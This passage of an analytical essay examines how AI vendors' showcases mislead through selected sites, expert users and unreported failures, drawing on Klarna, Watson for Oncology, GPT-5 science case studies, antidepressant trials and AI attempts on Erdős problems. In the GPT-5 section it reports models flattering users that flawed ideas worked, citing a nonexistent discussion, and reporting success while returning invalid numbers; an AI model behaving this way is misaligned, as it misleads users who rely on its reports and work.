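The average customer saves 6%. The 13 expected showcases are ten customers who save 30% and three who save 10%, so they average about 25.4%, which is 19.4 points too high. The formula gives the same bias. E[Dτ] is 0.33 percentage points, and subtracting 0.013 × 6 leaves a covariance of 0.252. Dividing that by 0.013 gives 19.4 points.

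Publishing more stories does not by itself shrink the bias. If the vendor doubles every chance in the table, Pr(D = 1) in the formula's denominator doubles, but so does the covariance. There are then 26 showcases, and they still average 25.4%. As with Opower, more cases from the same selection process make the wrong number look more solid. The bias shrinks only if the vendor starts to include customers it would previously have passed over.

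A weak correlation is enough to do this. The bias can also be written as

ρ × σ × √((1 − p) / p),

where ρ is the correlation between D and τ, σ is the standard deviation of the effect across sites (a measure of how widely it varies), and p is Pr(D = 1). In the example ρ is only 0.24. But when a vendor showcases 1.3% of its customers, the square root is 8.7, which turns a slight preference for good results into a fourfold exaggeration.

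Because the bias in this expression grows with σ, it could be larger for AI products than it was for Opower's letters. The letter was almost the same everywhere, yet its effect ranged from 0.50% to 2.63%. An AI system works with each customer's own data, software and staff, so its effects probably vary more. Readers can't calculate the bias for a real vendor, however, because they would need the results of the customers it did not showcase.

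### Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology, an early medical AI system that IBM sold in the 2010s, shows how much the site can matter. It recommended treatments for cancer patients, and specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer centre in New York, had helped to train it. Hospitals elsewhere tested it by comparing its recommendations with their own doctors' recommendations.

Somashekhar and colleagues reported in 2017 that Watson's recommendations matched those of doctors at Manipal, a hospital in Bengaluru, India, in 81% of colon cancer cases. Lee and colleagues reported in 2018 that the match was about 49% for colon cancer at Gil Medical Center in Incheon, South Korea. Agreement also varied by type of cancer. In a 2019 Chinese study, Zhou and colleagues found agreement in 96% of ovarian cancer cases but only 12% of stomach cancer cases.

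A hospital that had seen only the Bengaluru result would have had a poor idea of what to expect. Agreement with local doctors doesn't show that a system is right, and low agreement could mean that the doctors were making mistakes. But hospitals also differ in the age of their patients, the drugs they can get and what insurers will pay for. A system trained on the judgement of New York specialists would tend to fit best where doctors practise as they do in New York.

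### Klarna's customer-service assistant

Klarna is a Swedish payments company whose customer-service chatbot became one of the best-known AI showcases. The company was an unusually eager OpenAI customer. Fortune (2024) called it OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig", and it was the first European company to launch a ChatGPT plugin.

In February 2024 Klarna announced the chatbot's first-month results, which OpenAI's customer story *Klarna* repeats. The chatbot had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, got their problems solved in under two minutes rather than 11, and came back with the same problem 25% less often. Klarna expected the chatbot to add $40 million to its profits that year.

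The forecast of the assistant's savings was almost exactly right. Klarna reported savings of $39 million for 2024 in the filing for its planned stock-market listing, according to The Information, which called the figure "pitifully small" for a company that had talked so much about AI.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". Klarna would recruit people again so that customers could always reach a human. The change was smaller than the headlines suggested, though many readers took it as an admission that the showcase had failed. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that the new scheme had two agents at the time. A spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and was still not replacing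 most employees who left.

Klarna says its assistant and its human agents suit different work. March (2025), in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, quotes Siemiatkowski as saying that AI often handles basic tasks, such as checking a payment, more efficiently than people do, while customers with complex problems tend to be happier with a skilled agent. The company also said in its first-quarter 2025 report that satisfaction had not dropped after the assistant's launch.

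If that is right, the first-month figures partly reflect which questions the assistant got. Matching human agents' satisfaction scores is less impressive if the chatbot answers the easy questions and people answer the hard ones. At the workload Klarna claimed in 2024, the remaining third of the chats would have kept only about 350 agents busy. Yet in May 2025 Klarna was still using "the few thousand human agents" of outside contractors, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Those agents may also have handled phone calls and emails, but their number is some evidence that the assistant had taken over the quicker work. This resembles the electricity companies' choice to begin with their heaviest users, except that here the selection was among tasks rather than customers.

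Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tried the assistant in 2024, came to a similar view. Ivanova reports that it recited the company's documents and quickly passed him to a person, though he praised it for not making things up.

Klarna's most recent statements in this coverage, from November 2025, were its most positive. Customer Experience Dive (2025) reports that Siemiatkowski told investors the assistant now did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, and that Klarna still rated customer satisfaction "on-par" with that of human agents. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, disagreed. She called Klarna "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment" and said customers had complained of generic answers and an assistant that couldn't handle complicated questions.

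According to the same report, Klarna's customer service and operations cost $50 million in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. That cost rose by 19%, but active users rose by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. This is consistent with real savings, but it doesn't show that the assistant caused them.

Even if every figure from Klarna is accurate, there is good reason to expect smaller effects elsewhere. Siemiatkowski admitted that before the assistant arrived, Klarna "was not necessarily the best company in the world" at automated phone menus and help pages. March thinks many other companies have struggled to match Klarna's results because they had already dealt with many of the simple questions in cheaper ways. Klarna's effect may have been large because it was an enthusiastic early customer with poor self-service.

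## Choosing the user: experts, famous names and vendor help

The low death rates in the carotid trials depended on both the operation and the surgeons. A showcased result likewise depends on both the model and its user, and vendors often showcase users who are among the best in their fields. A famous name may make the account more persuasive, but the user's skill and access to the vendor can also improve the result.

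### What a user can add

A leading scientist or engineer may contribute several things that an ordinary customer can't:

- A suitable problem. Someone who knows both the field and the model can pick a question that is hard enough to impress people but of a kind the model handles well.
- Recognition of wrong answers, including ones that would convince a beginner.
- Informed retries. After a failure, an expert can often guess what went wrong and ask a better question.
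- Early access to models or settings that the public can't use yet.
- Help from the vendor's staff, who may write prompts, set up tools or run the model many times.

Retries help a user much more if they can recognise wrong answers. If each attempt independently has a one-in-four chance of success, a beginner who accepts the first answer is right 25% of the time, while an expert who spots every wrong answer and tries up to eight times gets a right one about 90% of the time. An expert who also improves the question after each failure should do even better.

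### The GPT-5 science experiments

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, November 2025) describes about a dozen cases in which scientists used OpenAI's model. Seven of the 14 authors list OpenAI as an affiliation. GPT-5 is now far behind the best models, so the cases are mostly of historical interest as evidence of what AI can do. They are still useful for studying users, because the scientists describe their own part in unusual detail and report failures as well as successes.

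Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at Vanderbilt University and OpenAI, had worked out the symmetries of an equation for waves around a rotating black hole. (A symmetry here is a transformation that turns one solution into another.) He asked GPT-5 Pro, a version of the model that reasons for longer, to find them. After five minutes it wrongly answered that there were only trivial ones. Lupsasca opened a new conversation and first asked about the simpler equation for flat space, with no black hole, which the model solved in about ten minutes. He then repeated the original question and got the right answer in 18 minutes.

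The model carried out a difficult calculation. But Lupsasca knew its first answer was wrong because he already had the right one, and he also knew that the flat-space equation had the same symmetry structure. A physicist without the right answer might have accepted the first one. Lupsasca concluded that the warm-up mattered. It may have, but he reports only one attempt without it, and a second might have succeeded.

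Robert Scherrer, also at Vanderbilt, had a similar advantage. He had spent about six months on an integral that describes gravitational waves from cosmic strings, hypothetical defects left over from the early universe, and had solved only half of the simplest case. GPT-5 Pro ran for several hours on the other half without answering, so he stopped it and tried again, mentioning his earlier paper. It produced a formula in 40 minutes, by a method he had not found. He already knew from his numerical results roughly what the formula should look like, which made a wrong one easier to catch.

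Some of the cases also relied on OpenAI's own resources. In one, GPT-5 Pro improved a bound on the step size of a standard optimisation method from 1/L to 1.5/L, where L measures how sharply the function's slope can change. The best possible bound is 1.75/L, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI writes that the company's internal models, which could run for a few hours, found it too. He also says that this was his first attempt at such an experiment, a detail that showcases usually leave out.

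Expert users can catch a model's mistakes without recognising that its correct answer has already been published. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 how many checks a code needs in order to exclude a certain family of patterns built from networks of n points. It kept answering that the number was about n, gave several faulty proofs, and cited an online discussion that did not exist. They rejected all of this, and it eventually gave a correct proof that at least n/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary. They then found a construction showing that this number is enough. They later learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the same result nearly three years earlier, with the same proof of the lower bound.

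Timothy Gowers's account is the most restrained. He had "not (yet)" seen a model make a decisive contribution to his research, but he found GPT-5 useful for locating known results, solving small subproblems and explaining why his ideas would fail. In one case it took 22 seconds to prove a statement he needed, using a lemma he had not heard of, and he estimated that this saved him between one and three hours. His students then pointed out that the statement assumed too much to be useful. When he asked vaguer questions, the model tended to tell him that his ideas worked and fill in details that did not survive checking. (Gowers was describing the models of late 2025. Six months later he was praising OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture.)

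Brian Spears, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, used GPT-5 to model how burning spreads through fusion fuel. It set up the equations well, but he calls it "a bad designer" that returned noise or invalid numbers while reporting success. He thinks getting past this requires "a very confident physicist".

Spears estimated that six hours with the model had replaced six person-months of work, a speed-up of about 1,000 times. At 160 working hours a month, the speed-up would be 160 times. Both figures depend on his guess about how long the work would otherwise have taken, and experts can badly misjudge that. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites a study of open-source software professionals who thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 20% slower.

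### How OpenAI publicised the cases

OpenAI's announcement, *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (2025), has a good section on limitations, which describes the cases as "curated illustrations" and "not a systematic sample" and warns that expert oversight is essential. The summaries near the top of the page are worded less carefully.

One case concerns a problem of Erdős about sets of whole numbers. According to OpenAI, two researchers were "stuck on the final step" when GPT-5 gave them a new idea. The paper instead describes the model's step as "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics". The prompt built on comments that other mathematicians had posted on a website, GPT-5 made numerous errors when it tried to develop its idea, and the researchers did the remaining work.

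The difference is larger in the immunology case. Derya Unutmaz's laboratory had exposed human T cells, a type of immune cell, to 2-DG, a molecule that resembles glucose. Two weeks later the culture contained many more Th17 cells, an inflammatory type of T cell. GPT-5 Pro suggested that 2-DG had disrupted N-linked glycosylation, the process of attaching sugars to proteins. This would weaken the receptor for IL-2, a signal that normally limits Th17 cells. The model proposed adding mannose, a sugar that should undo the disruption.

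OpenAI announced that the model had "suggested an experiment that proved it". But the laboratory had done the mannose experiment years before and described it in a preprint. Unutmaz says so in the paper and adds that GPT-5 Pro may have had access to the finding.

The preprint contains more of the explanation than his caveat suggests. Chen, Kozhaya and colleagues (2022) had already proposed in *Modulation of glucose metabolism by 2-Deoxy-D-Glucose (2DG)* that 2-DG might act partly through N-linked glycosylation. They found that mannose restored the IL-2 receptor and cited earlier work in which reduced glycosylation promoted Th17 cells. They did not state that weaker IL-2 signalling could connect these findings. That connection may well be GPT-5's contribution, and Unutmaz considers it valuable, but the mannose result doesn't prove it. When the paper came out, the laboratory had not done the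 IL-2 experiments that the model had suggested to test it.

By June 2026 OpenAI had turned the case into a customer story, *How GPT‑5 helped immunologist Derya Unutmaz solve a 3-year-old mystery* (2026). The story leaves out the preprint and the mannose experiment, but it acknowledges that someone without Unutmaz's expertise could not have told whether the model's insight was important.

The story's best evidence is that GPT-5 Pro correctly predicted that T cells treated with 2-DG would kill more lymphoma cells, a result it could not have read because it was unpublished. But there were only three broad possibilities (more, fewer or about the same). Unutmaz had also just given the model data in which 2-DG lowered two receptors that restrain T cells, which pointed towards more killing.

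On a later page, OpenAI cites the paper as early evidence that GPT-5 "can measurably accelerate scientific workflows". In the cases above, the scientists estimated the time savings themselves, and none of them did the same work without the model for comparison.

### Do expert users inflate results?

Ordinary users would therefore probably get less out of the same system. In medicine, there is good evidence that they can get much less than the model's performance on its own would suggest.

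In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name relevant conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three AI models or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search.

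The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better than these users, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The groups were about equally good at deciding what to do.

The transcripts help explain the drop. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with incomplete information. People then left some correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were correct, so participants could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones.

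Bean and colleagues tested older models, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The study also had no group of doctors using the models. But the 94.9% figure comes from giving the models complete case descriptions written by doctors, so it doesn't really measure the models without a user. A showcase in which a physician uses the model would probably come closer to that figure than to 34.5%.

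*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial with a similarly disappointing result. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on making a virus. Of those with AI models and the internet, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. Only nine people finished, so the result is consistent with the models having more than doubled the chance of success. Hong and colleagues suggest that a lack of expertise may explain why their novices did so much worse with AI than the trained researchers in published successes. That is plausible, but the trial included no experts for comparison.

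#### Where novices gain more

In customer support the pattern is reversed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, reports that they found the assistant raised productivity overall and helped newer and less skilled agents most, while the most skilled or experienced gained no significant benefit. The text of the conversations showed weaker agents beginning to write more like the best ones when they had the assistant, which may explain their larger gains.

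A vendor that publicised only the best agents in that study would have understated the benefit. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar result from a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. An AI tool shortened chats and raised customer ratings, but could disrupt the work of top-performing agents.

When AI gives business advice, its effect seems to depend on how well the user was already doing. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, randomly chose which of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs would get advice from an assistant built on GPT-4, and followed them all for five months. The published version reports no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. But the assistant made entrepreneurs who had been doing badly at the start do nearly 10% worse, while those who had been doing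 well may have gained more than 15%.

The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but apparently differed in which advice they followed. A showcase of the most successful entrepreneurs would have presented a real benefit that the average user did not get and that weaker entrepreneurs could not safely expect.

#### What the direction depends on

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* notes that researchers have no unified framework to explain such conflicting results. One explanation that fits these studies is that novices gain most when the system gives them expert knowledge they can use immediately, such as a suggested reply to a customer, while experts gain more when the user has to describe the problem well or choose between good and bad suggestions.

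A model sometimes does better alone than with a user. On one biology test, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports an average score of 25% for novices with AI, 33% for experts without it and 49% for the best model alone. On two other tests, the assisted novices beat the experts. So an expert doesn't always do better than a beginner with a good model, and a showcase with an expert may even understate what the model can do.

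The direction of the bias also depends on whether the reader wants to predict how well people will perform with AI or how much AI will improve their performance. Experts usually perform better with AI than ordinary users do, if only because they start from a higher level, but in customer support they improved least.

### Comparing four groups

A researcher needs to test both experts and ordinary users, with and without the system, to separate the user's contribution from the system's. For each group, the improvement from the system is the average result with it minus the average result without it.

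A showcase gives E₁, or rather one favourable example of it. An ordinary reader who compares that with what they achieve now is calculating

E₁ − O₀ = (E₁ − E₀) + (E₀ − O₀).

The last bracket is the experts' head start, which has nothing to do with the system. In this invented example, the results are the percentage of tasks that users complete correctly:

| Task and user | Without AI | With AI | Gain (points) |
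|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support, ordinary users | 50% | 65% | 15 |
| Customer support, experts | 80% | 81% | 1 |
| Business decisions, ordinary users | 40% | 36% | −4 |
| Business decisions, experts | 60% | 70% | 10 |

The AI system would raise an ordinary user's score by 15 points on support tasks and lower it by 4 points on business decisions. Showcases of expert users make both look about equally promising. An ordinary user who reads that experts get 81% of support tasks right with AI may hope to improve by 31 points, and the same reasoning suggests a 30-point improvement on business decisions.

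A researcher can't assign expertise at random, but can randomly choose which experts and which non-experts get the system. All four resulting groups should get the same tasks and time limit, and the graders should not know who used AI. Someone other than the users or the vendor should choose the tasks, because experts could otherwise pick problems that suit the model.

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, came close to this design with 179 students, most of them in engineering. They used a 15-question test to divide the students into novices and advanced learners, then randomly assigned members of each group to study a technical subject for three days, either with ChatGPT or with any other resources. ChatGPT improved scores on average. Students who were skilled at using AI gained most, and those with little skill gained less or even lost, but prior knowledge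 of the subject did not predict who gained.

The finding is a reason not to treat "expert" as a single quality, since a user may know the subject well but not the tool. It is weaker evidence about famous scientists, because a student needed only eight correct answers out of 15 to count as "advanced". The students also rated their own skill with AI in a survey. Because the subject they studied was AI language models, that skill may have been hard to separate from knowledge of the subject.

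Learning whether experts gain more than novices takes a much larger study than learning whether the system helps on average. With four equal groups (experts and novices, with and without the system) and equally variable results, the estimate of the difference between the two gains has twice the standard error of the estimate of the average gain. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, estimating the difference as precisely as the average takes four times as many people. So a study just large enough to show that a system helps will usually be too small to show whether experts or novices gain more.

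With four groups, the researcher still can't separate the effect of expertise from that of the vendor's help. They would also have to randomly assign some of the people using the system to get help from the vendor's staff, and give the rest only the product as customers buy it.

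## Choosing what to report: missing failures and unknown numbers of attempts

A vendor that chose an ordinary site and user could still mislead readers by publishing only the attempt that worked. This is reporting bias, and measuring it requires a list of all the attempts, preferably made before anyone knew the results. Medicine has such lists because drug companies have to tell regulators about trials that they may never publish.

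### Antidepressant trials

Before a company tests a new drug for the American market, it has to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for each trial, stating the main outcome it will measure and how it will analyse the data. When the company applies for approval, it submits the results, and FDA statisticians check them against the plan. The FDA's files therefore include the trials that went badly.

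Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, compared the agency's trial files with the medical journals. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, which he and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008, covered 12 antidepressants. The files held 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
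|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive, whereas 38 of the 74 trials in the FDA's files (51%) were positive.

The drugs also looked more effective in the journals. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's advantage over a placebo in standard deviations, so that they could combine trials with different rating scales. The average advantage was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third larger. The increase for individual drugs ranged from 11% to 69%.

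Missing trials explain only part of the increase. By the FDA's analysis, the average effect was 0.37 in the published trials and 0.15 in the unpublished ones, so leaving out the unpublished trials raises the overall average from 0.31 to 0.37. The rest of the increase came from how the journal articles presented their results. In the 11 trials that the journals presented as positive but the FDA had not judged positive, the articles departed from the methods in the original plan.

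A vendor and its customer can also wait for the results before choosing which figure to put in the headline of a customer story. Suppose a product has no effect, but the customer tracks 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of improving impressively by luck. The chance that at least one of them does so is 64%.

When Turner and colleagues combined all the FDA's trials of each drug, all 12 drugs still beat the placebo, so the bias doesn't explain the whole effect. They couldn't tell whether companies had held back the missing papers or journals had rejected them. That question doesn't arise with a showcase, because the vendor is also the publisher.

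In 2022 Turner and colleagues repeated the comparison in *PLOS Medicine* for four newer antidepressants. The FDA had judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and all 15 appeared in journals. Seven of the other 15 appeared with results that matched the FDA's verdict, compared with three of 36 for the older drugs. The average effect was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals, an exaggeration of 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs. Between the two generations of drugs, leading journals began requiring researchers to register trials publicly, and a 2007 American law made registration compulsory for most drug trials. These changes probably helped, although comparing a few drugs before and after can't prove it.

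### What is missing from AI mathematics

AI vendors don't have to file a plan before they start a pilot, so nobody can check their customer stories in this way. Mathematics is a partial exception, because it has public lists of open problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues more than 1,000 problems posed by Paul Erdős and marks which are still open. The list doesn't show which problems a vendor tried, but it gives outsiders a set of problems on which they can count failures themselves.

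Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, complained that most of the evidence about AI's mathematical ability did not come from controlled conditions. He named four shortcomings:

- Reporting bias. People announce successes and not failures, so the success rate is unknown.
- Costs. Vendors often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing power they used.
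- Human help. Mathematicians may have steered the model towards the answer.
- Contamination. Some or all of the solution may already have been in the literature, and so in the model's training data.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a test they designed for the research group Epoch AI, Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth, the lack of comparison across models. Vendors don't run different models on the same problems, so a reader can't tell which models are better or when AI first became able to solve a given problem. Their test fixes the problems and the budget in advance and counts every failure. The best of the five models tested, GPT-6 Astra, solved two of 68 conjectures.

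Tao also gave a template for claims about AI in mathematics: some tools will, at some expense and with some supervision, accomplish some tasks with some success rate. Each "some" is a blank to fill in. Announcements of solved problems usually describe the task in detail but often omit the success rate.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) presented "a selection of ten" results on problems whose main result had not been improved for at least a decade. OpenAI gave a cost of less than $2,000 per result but, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted, did not say on how many other problems it had spent $2,000 without finding a solution. If one attempt in ten had succeeded, the true cost per solution would have been up to $20,000.

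Contamination can be hard to judge even for experts. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column since October 2025, but mostly by finding solutions that people had already published. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, produced a proof for problem 281. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, Tao called this perhaps the clearest case so far of an AI solving an open problem. People later found that the existing literature already settled the problem, although the model had apparently found its own proof, which Tao considered "rather different" from earlier ones.

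### A database of attempts

The same month, the mathematician Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven published a database of attempts by leading AI models on open problems, including the failures. Tao (2026) recommended it in a social media post. He wrote that people who make no progress with an AI tool have little reason to report it, and that such reports are less likely to spread.

Tao put the success rate on the Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two", with the successes heavily concentrated among the easiest problems. With more than 600 problems still open, that amounts to perhaps six to 12 solutions, a total he found impressive despite the low rate. Someone who followed only the announcements would have seen a steady run of solved problems and none of the hundreds of failures.

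The rate depends on what people count as a success. The database's website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, has nine labels for attempts. "Accepted" means someone has verified the answer and supplied a citation, while "technicality" means the answer fits the wording of the problem but not its intention. Other labels cover answers that repeat a known result, follow trivially from one, or look promising but still need checking.

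The success rate on open problems can also fall while models improve. Once an AI solves the easy problems, they are no longer open, so the next model faces a harder set. Measuring progress requires testing each model on the same problems.

### Aletheia, a vendor's study that counted failures

A vendor can also publish its own failures. During one week in December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an AI agent built on its Gemini model, on all 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) followed Tao's advice and reported the failures prominently in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*.

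Aletheia's answer-checking component marked 212 answers as potentially correct. Most of the mathematicians who reviewed these did not specialise in the relevant area, so they first quickly narrowed the answers to 27 promising candidates, which specialists then examined closely. Twelve answers were too ambiguous to grade, in some cases because the question was open-ended.

| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
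|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that people could grade | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new | 5 | 0.7% |

The other 137 gradable answers, or 68.5%, were fundamentally flawed, even though Aletheia had already checked them.

Most of the technically correct answers were also useless, because 50 of the 63 solved a version of the problem that Erdős had not meant, often a trivial one. Aletheia had usually misread a technical term with more than one accepted meaning, because nobody had given it the definitions on Bloom's website. In other cases, something was missing from the problem statement on the website or from Erdős's own. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a fairly difficult problem as it was stated on the website. That statement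 matched the one in one of Erdős's papers, but Erdős had made a mistake in it.

In five of the 13 remaining answers, Aletheia found that someone had already published a solution. In three, it worked out a solution that people later found in the literature. The last five were apparently new, but three of these settled only one part of a multi-part problem. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the five would merit a research paper by itself and that some were at the level of graduate-student exercises.

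They had earlier counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to five as they searched the literature and consulted outside experts, which they found harder than checking the proofs. A vendor that announced its results before doing this work could have claimed four too many.

### Why 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs

If only complete and apparently new solutions count, Aletheia solved two of the 700 open Erdős problems, or 0.3%. Counting all 13 of its answers would give 1.9%, but five of those were existing solutions that it had located, which is useful work but not proving anything, and three others were only partial solutions.

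The true number of correct proofs could also be higher than the study found. People read only the answers that had passed Aletheia's own check, so they never saw any correct proofs that it rejected. The non-specialists who screened the answers first may have missed some too, since Feng and colleagues accepted noisier judgements to work faster.

The 700 problems are not a fair test either. At least eight already had published solutions. Some were stated incorrectly and others may be impossible for anyone to solve, so even a perfect mathematician might not score 100%.

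The right number depends on what the reader wants to know. A mathematician deciding whether to read through such a set of answers should divide 13 by the 200 that could be graded, which gives about one useful answer in 15. Feng and colleagues point out that claims about AI "accelerating science" tend to leave out the work of checking answers. People cite the tasks AI finished faster than a person would have, but not the hours experts spent on wrong answers or on finding out that a correct answer wasn't new.

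These rates are now well out of date. In January 2026 Tao thought a typical Erdős problem was still out of reach. Four months later an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, problem 90 on Bloom's list. In July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample, found with Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials. His proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude followed in November. Bloom had criticised the use of his website as a test of AI, partly because many of the problems models solved were obscure. Adamczewski and Bloom now describe the solutions to problem 90 and two other well-known problems as "a watershed moment".

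### Counts that don't match

Other vendors have started to report how many attempts they made, but these figures are often hard to use. When OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, it said in the accompanying *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was also publishing statistics on the number of problems attempted. This was more than it had disclosed with its ten results in August. OpenAI said it had drawn on the advice of an independent group of mathematicians, which had just published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) after a survey with more than 600 replies. However, OpenAI did not follow the group's request to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use.

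According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the papers into 372 groups. Dividing the number of papers by the number of problems gives about 18%, and using groups instead of papers gives about 9%. Neither figure is a success rate, because several papers may address the same problem and a group may not correspond to a single problem.

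Adamczewski and Bloom found a similar mismatch in Google DeepMind's result of nine successes on 353 open Erdős problems. The 353 were formal statements, some of them parts or variants of the same problem. The nine successes covered seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved.

Success can also mean something much easier than a solution. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that four mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known answer in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. The 34% rate of improvement is far above the 1% to 2% in the January database, but it doesn't show that AlphaEvolve is better at mathematics, because the team chose which problems to try and counted small improvements as successes.

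*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that it used to be rational for researchers to leave failures unpublished, because finding someone else's failed attempt took more effort than repeating it. Language models can now search and summarise large numbers of failures with little effort. AI vendors have even less excuse for not reporting failures, since software can log every attempt as it happens. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in mathematics, want each research claim to come with a record of computing resources, human interventions and review history. With that record, a reader could at least see how much computing and human help a success required.

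### How much a selected success is worth

Suppose a reader wants to know whether a system solves a certain kind of problem 50% or 2% of the time, and considers the two rates equally likely. The vendor then reports a success.

If the vendor planned a single attempt and would have reported the result either way, the success is strong evidence. It had a 50% chance of happening with the better system and a 2% chance with the worse one, so it favours the better system by 25 to 1. The reader should now be about 96% sure that the system is the better one.

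Now suppose the vendor made 200 attempts and picked one success to publish. The two showcases could be word-for-word identical. The better system was practically certain to succeed at least once, but the worse system also had a chance of 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98.2%. The published success favours the better system by only about 1.02 to 1, so the reader should raise their probability that it is the better system from 50% to 50.4%.

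| Attempts | Chance of a success to publish, 50% system | Chance of a success to publish, 2% system | Odds in favour of the 50% system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 25 to 1 |
| 5 | 97% | 9.6% | 10 to 1 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 33% | 3 to 1 |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 64% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 98.2% | 1.02 to 1 |

Readers rarely know how many attempts there were, and even a slight suspicion that there were many weakens the evidence a lot. A reader might be 90% confident that there was only one attempt and see a 10% chance that there were 200. That reader would expect a publishable success 55% of the time from the better system (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1) and about 11.6% of the time from the worse one (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.982). The odds fall from 25 to 1 to less than 5 to 1.

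If the vendor instead disclosed all 200 results, about 100 successes would show beyond reasonable doubt that the system was the better one, and about four would show that it was the worse one. If the vendor leaves out the failures, a reader can learn almost nothing about the success rate from the same 200 attempts.

Even a selected success is evidence against very low success rates. A system that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2% chance of succeeding at all in 200, so a published success still favours the 50% system over the weaker one by about 50 to 1. Selection mainly stops a reader from distinguishing between systems that would all have produced something to publish. These calculations also assume that attempts are independent, and concern only the success rate, not whether the system can solve the problem at all.

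### When failures spread more easily

The same arithmetic applies to failures. A system that works 98% of the time has a 98.2% chance of failing at least once in 200 attempts, so one embarrassing mistake picked out by a critic is very weak evidence of how often the system fails. Vendors prefer to publish successes, but journalists and rivals may prefer failures, especially when expectations are high. Coverage of Klarna's return to human agents, for example, made a scheme with two agents sound like a wholesale retreat.

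The most widely repeated failure statistic comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report from NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Aditya Challapally and colleagues wrote that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. Fortune turned this into the headline claim that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, and many other outlets repeated it.

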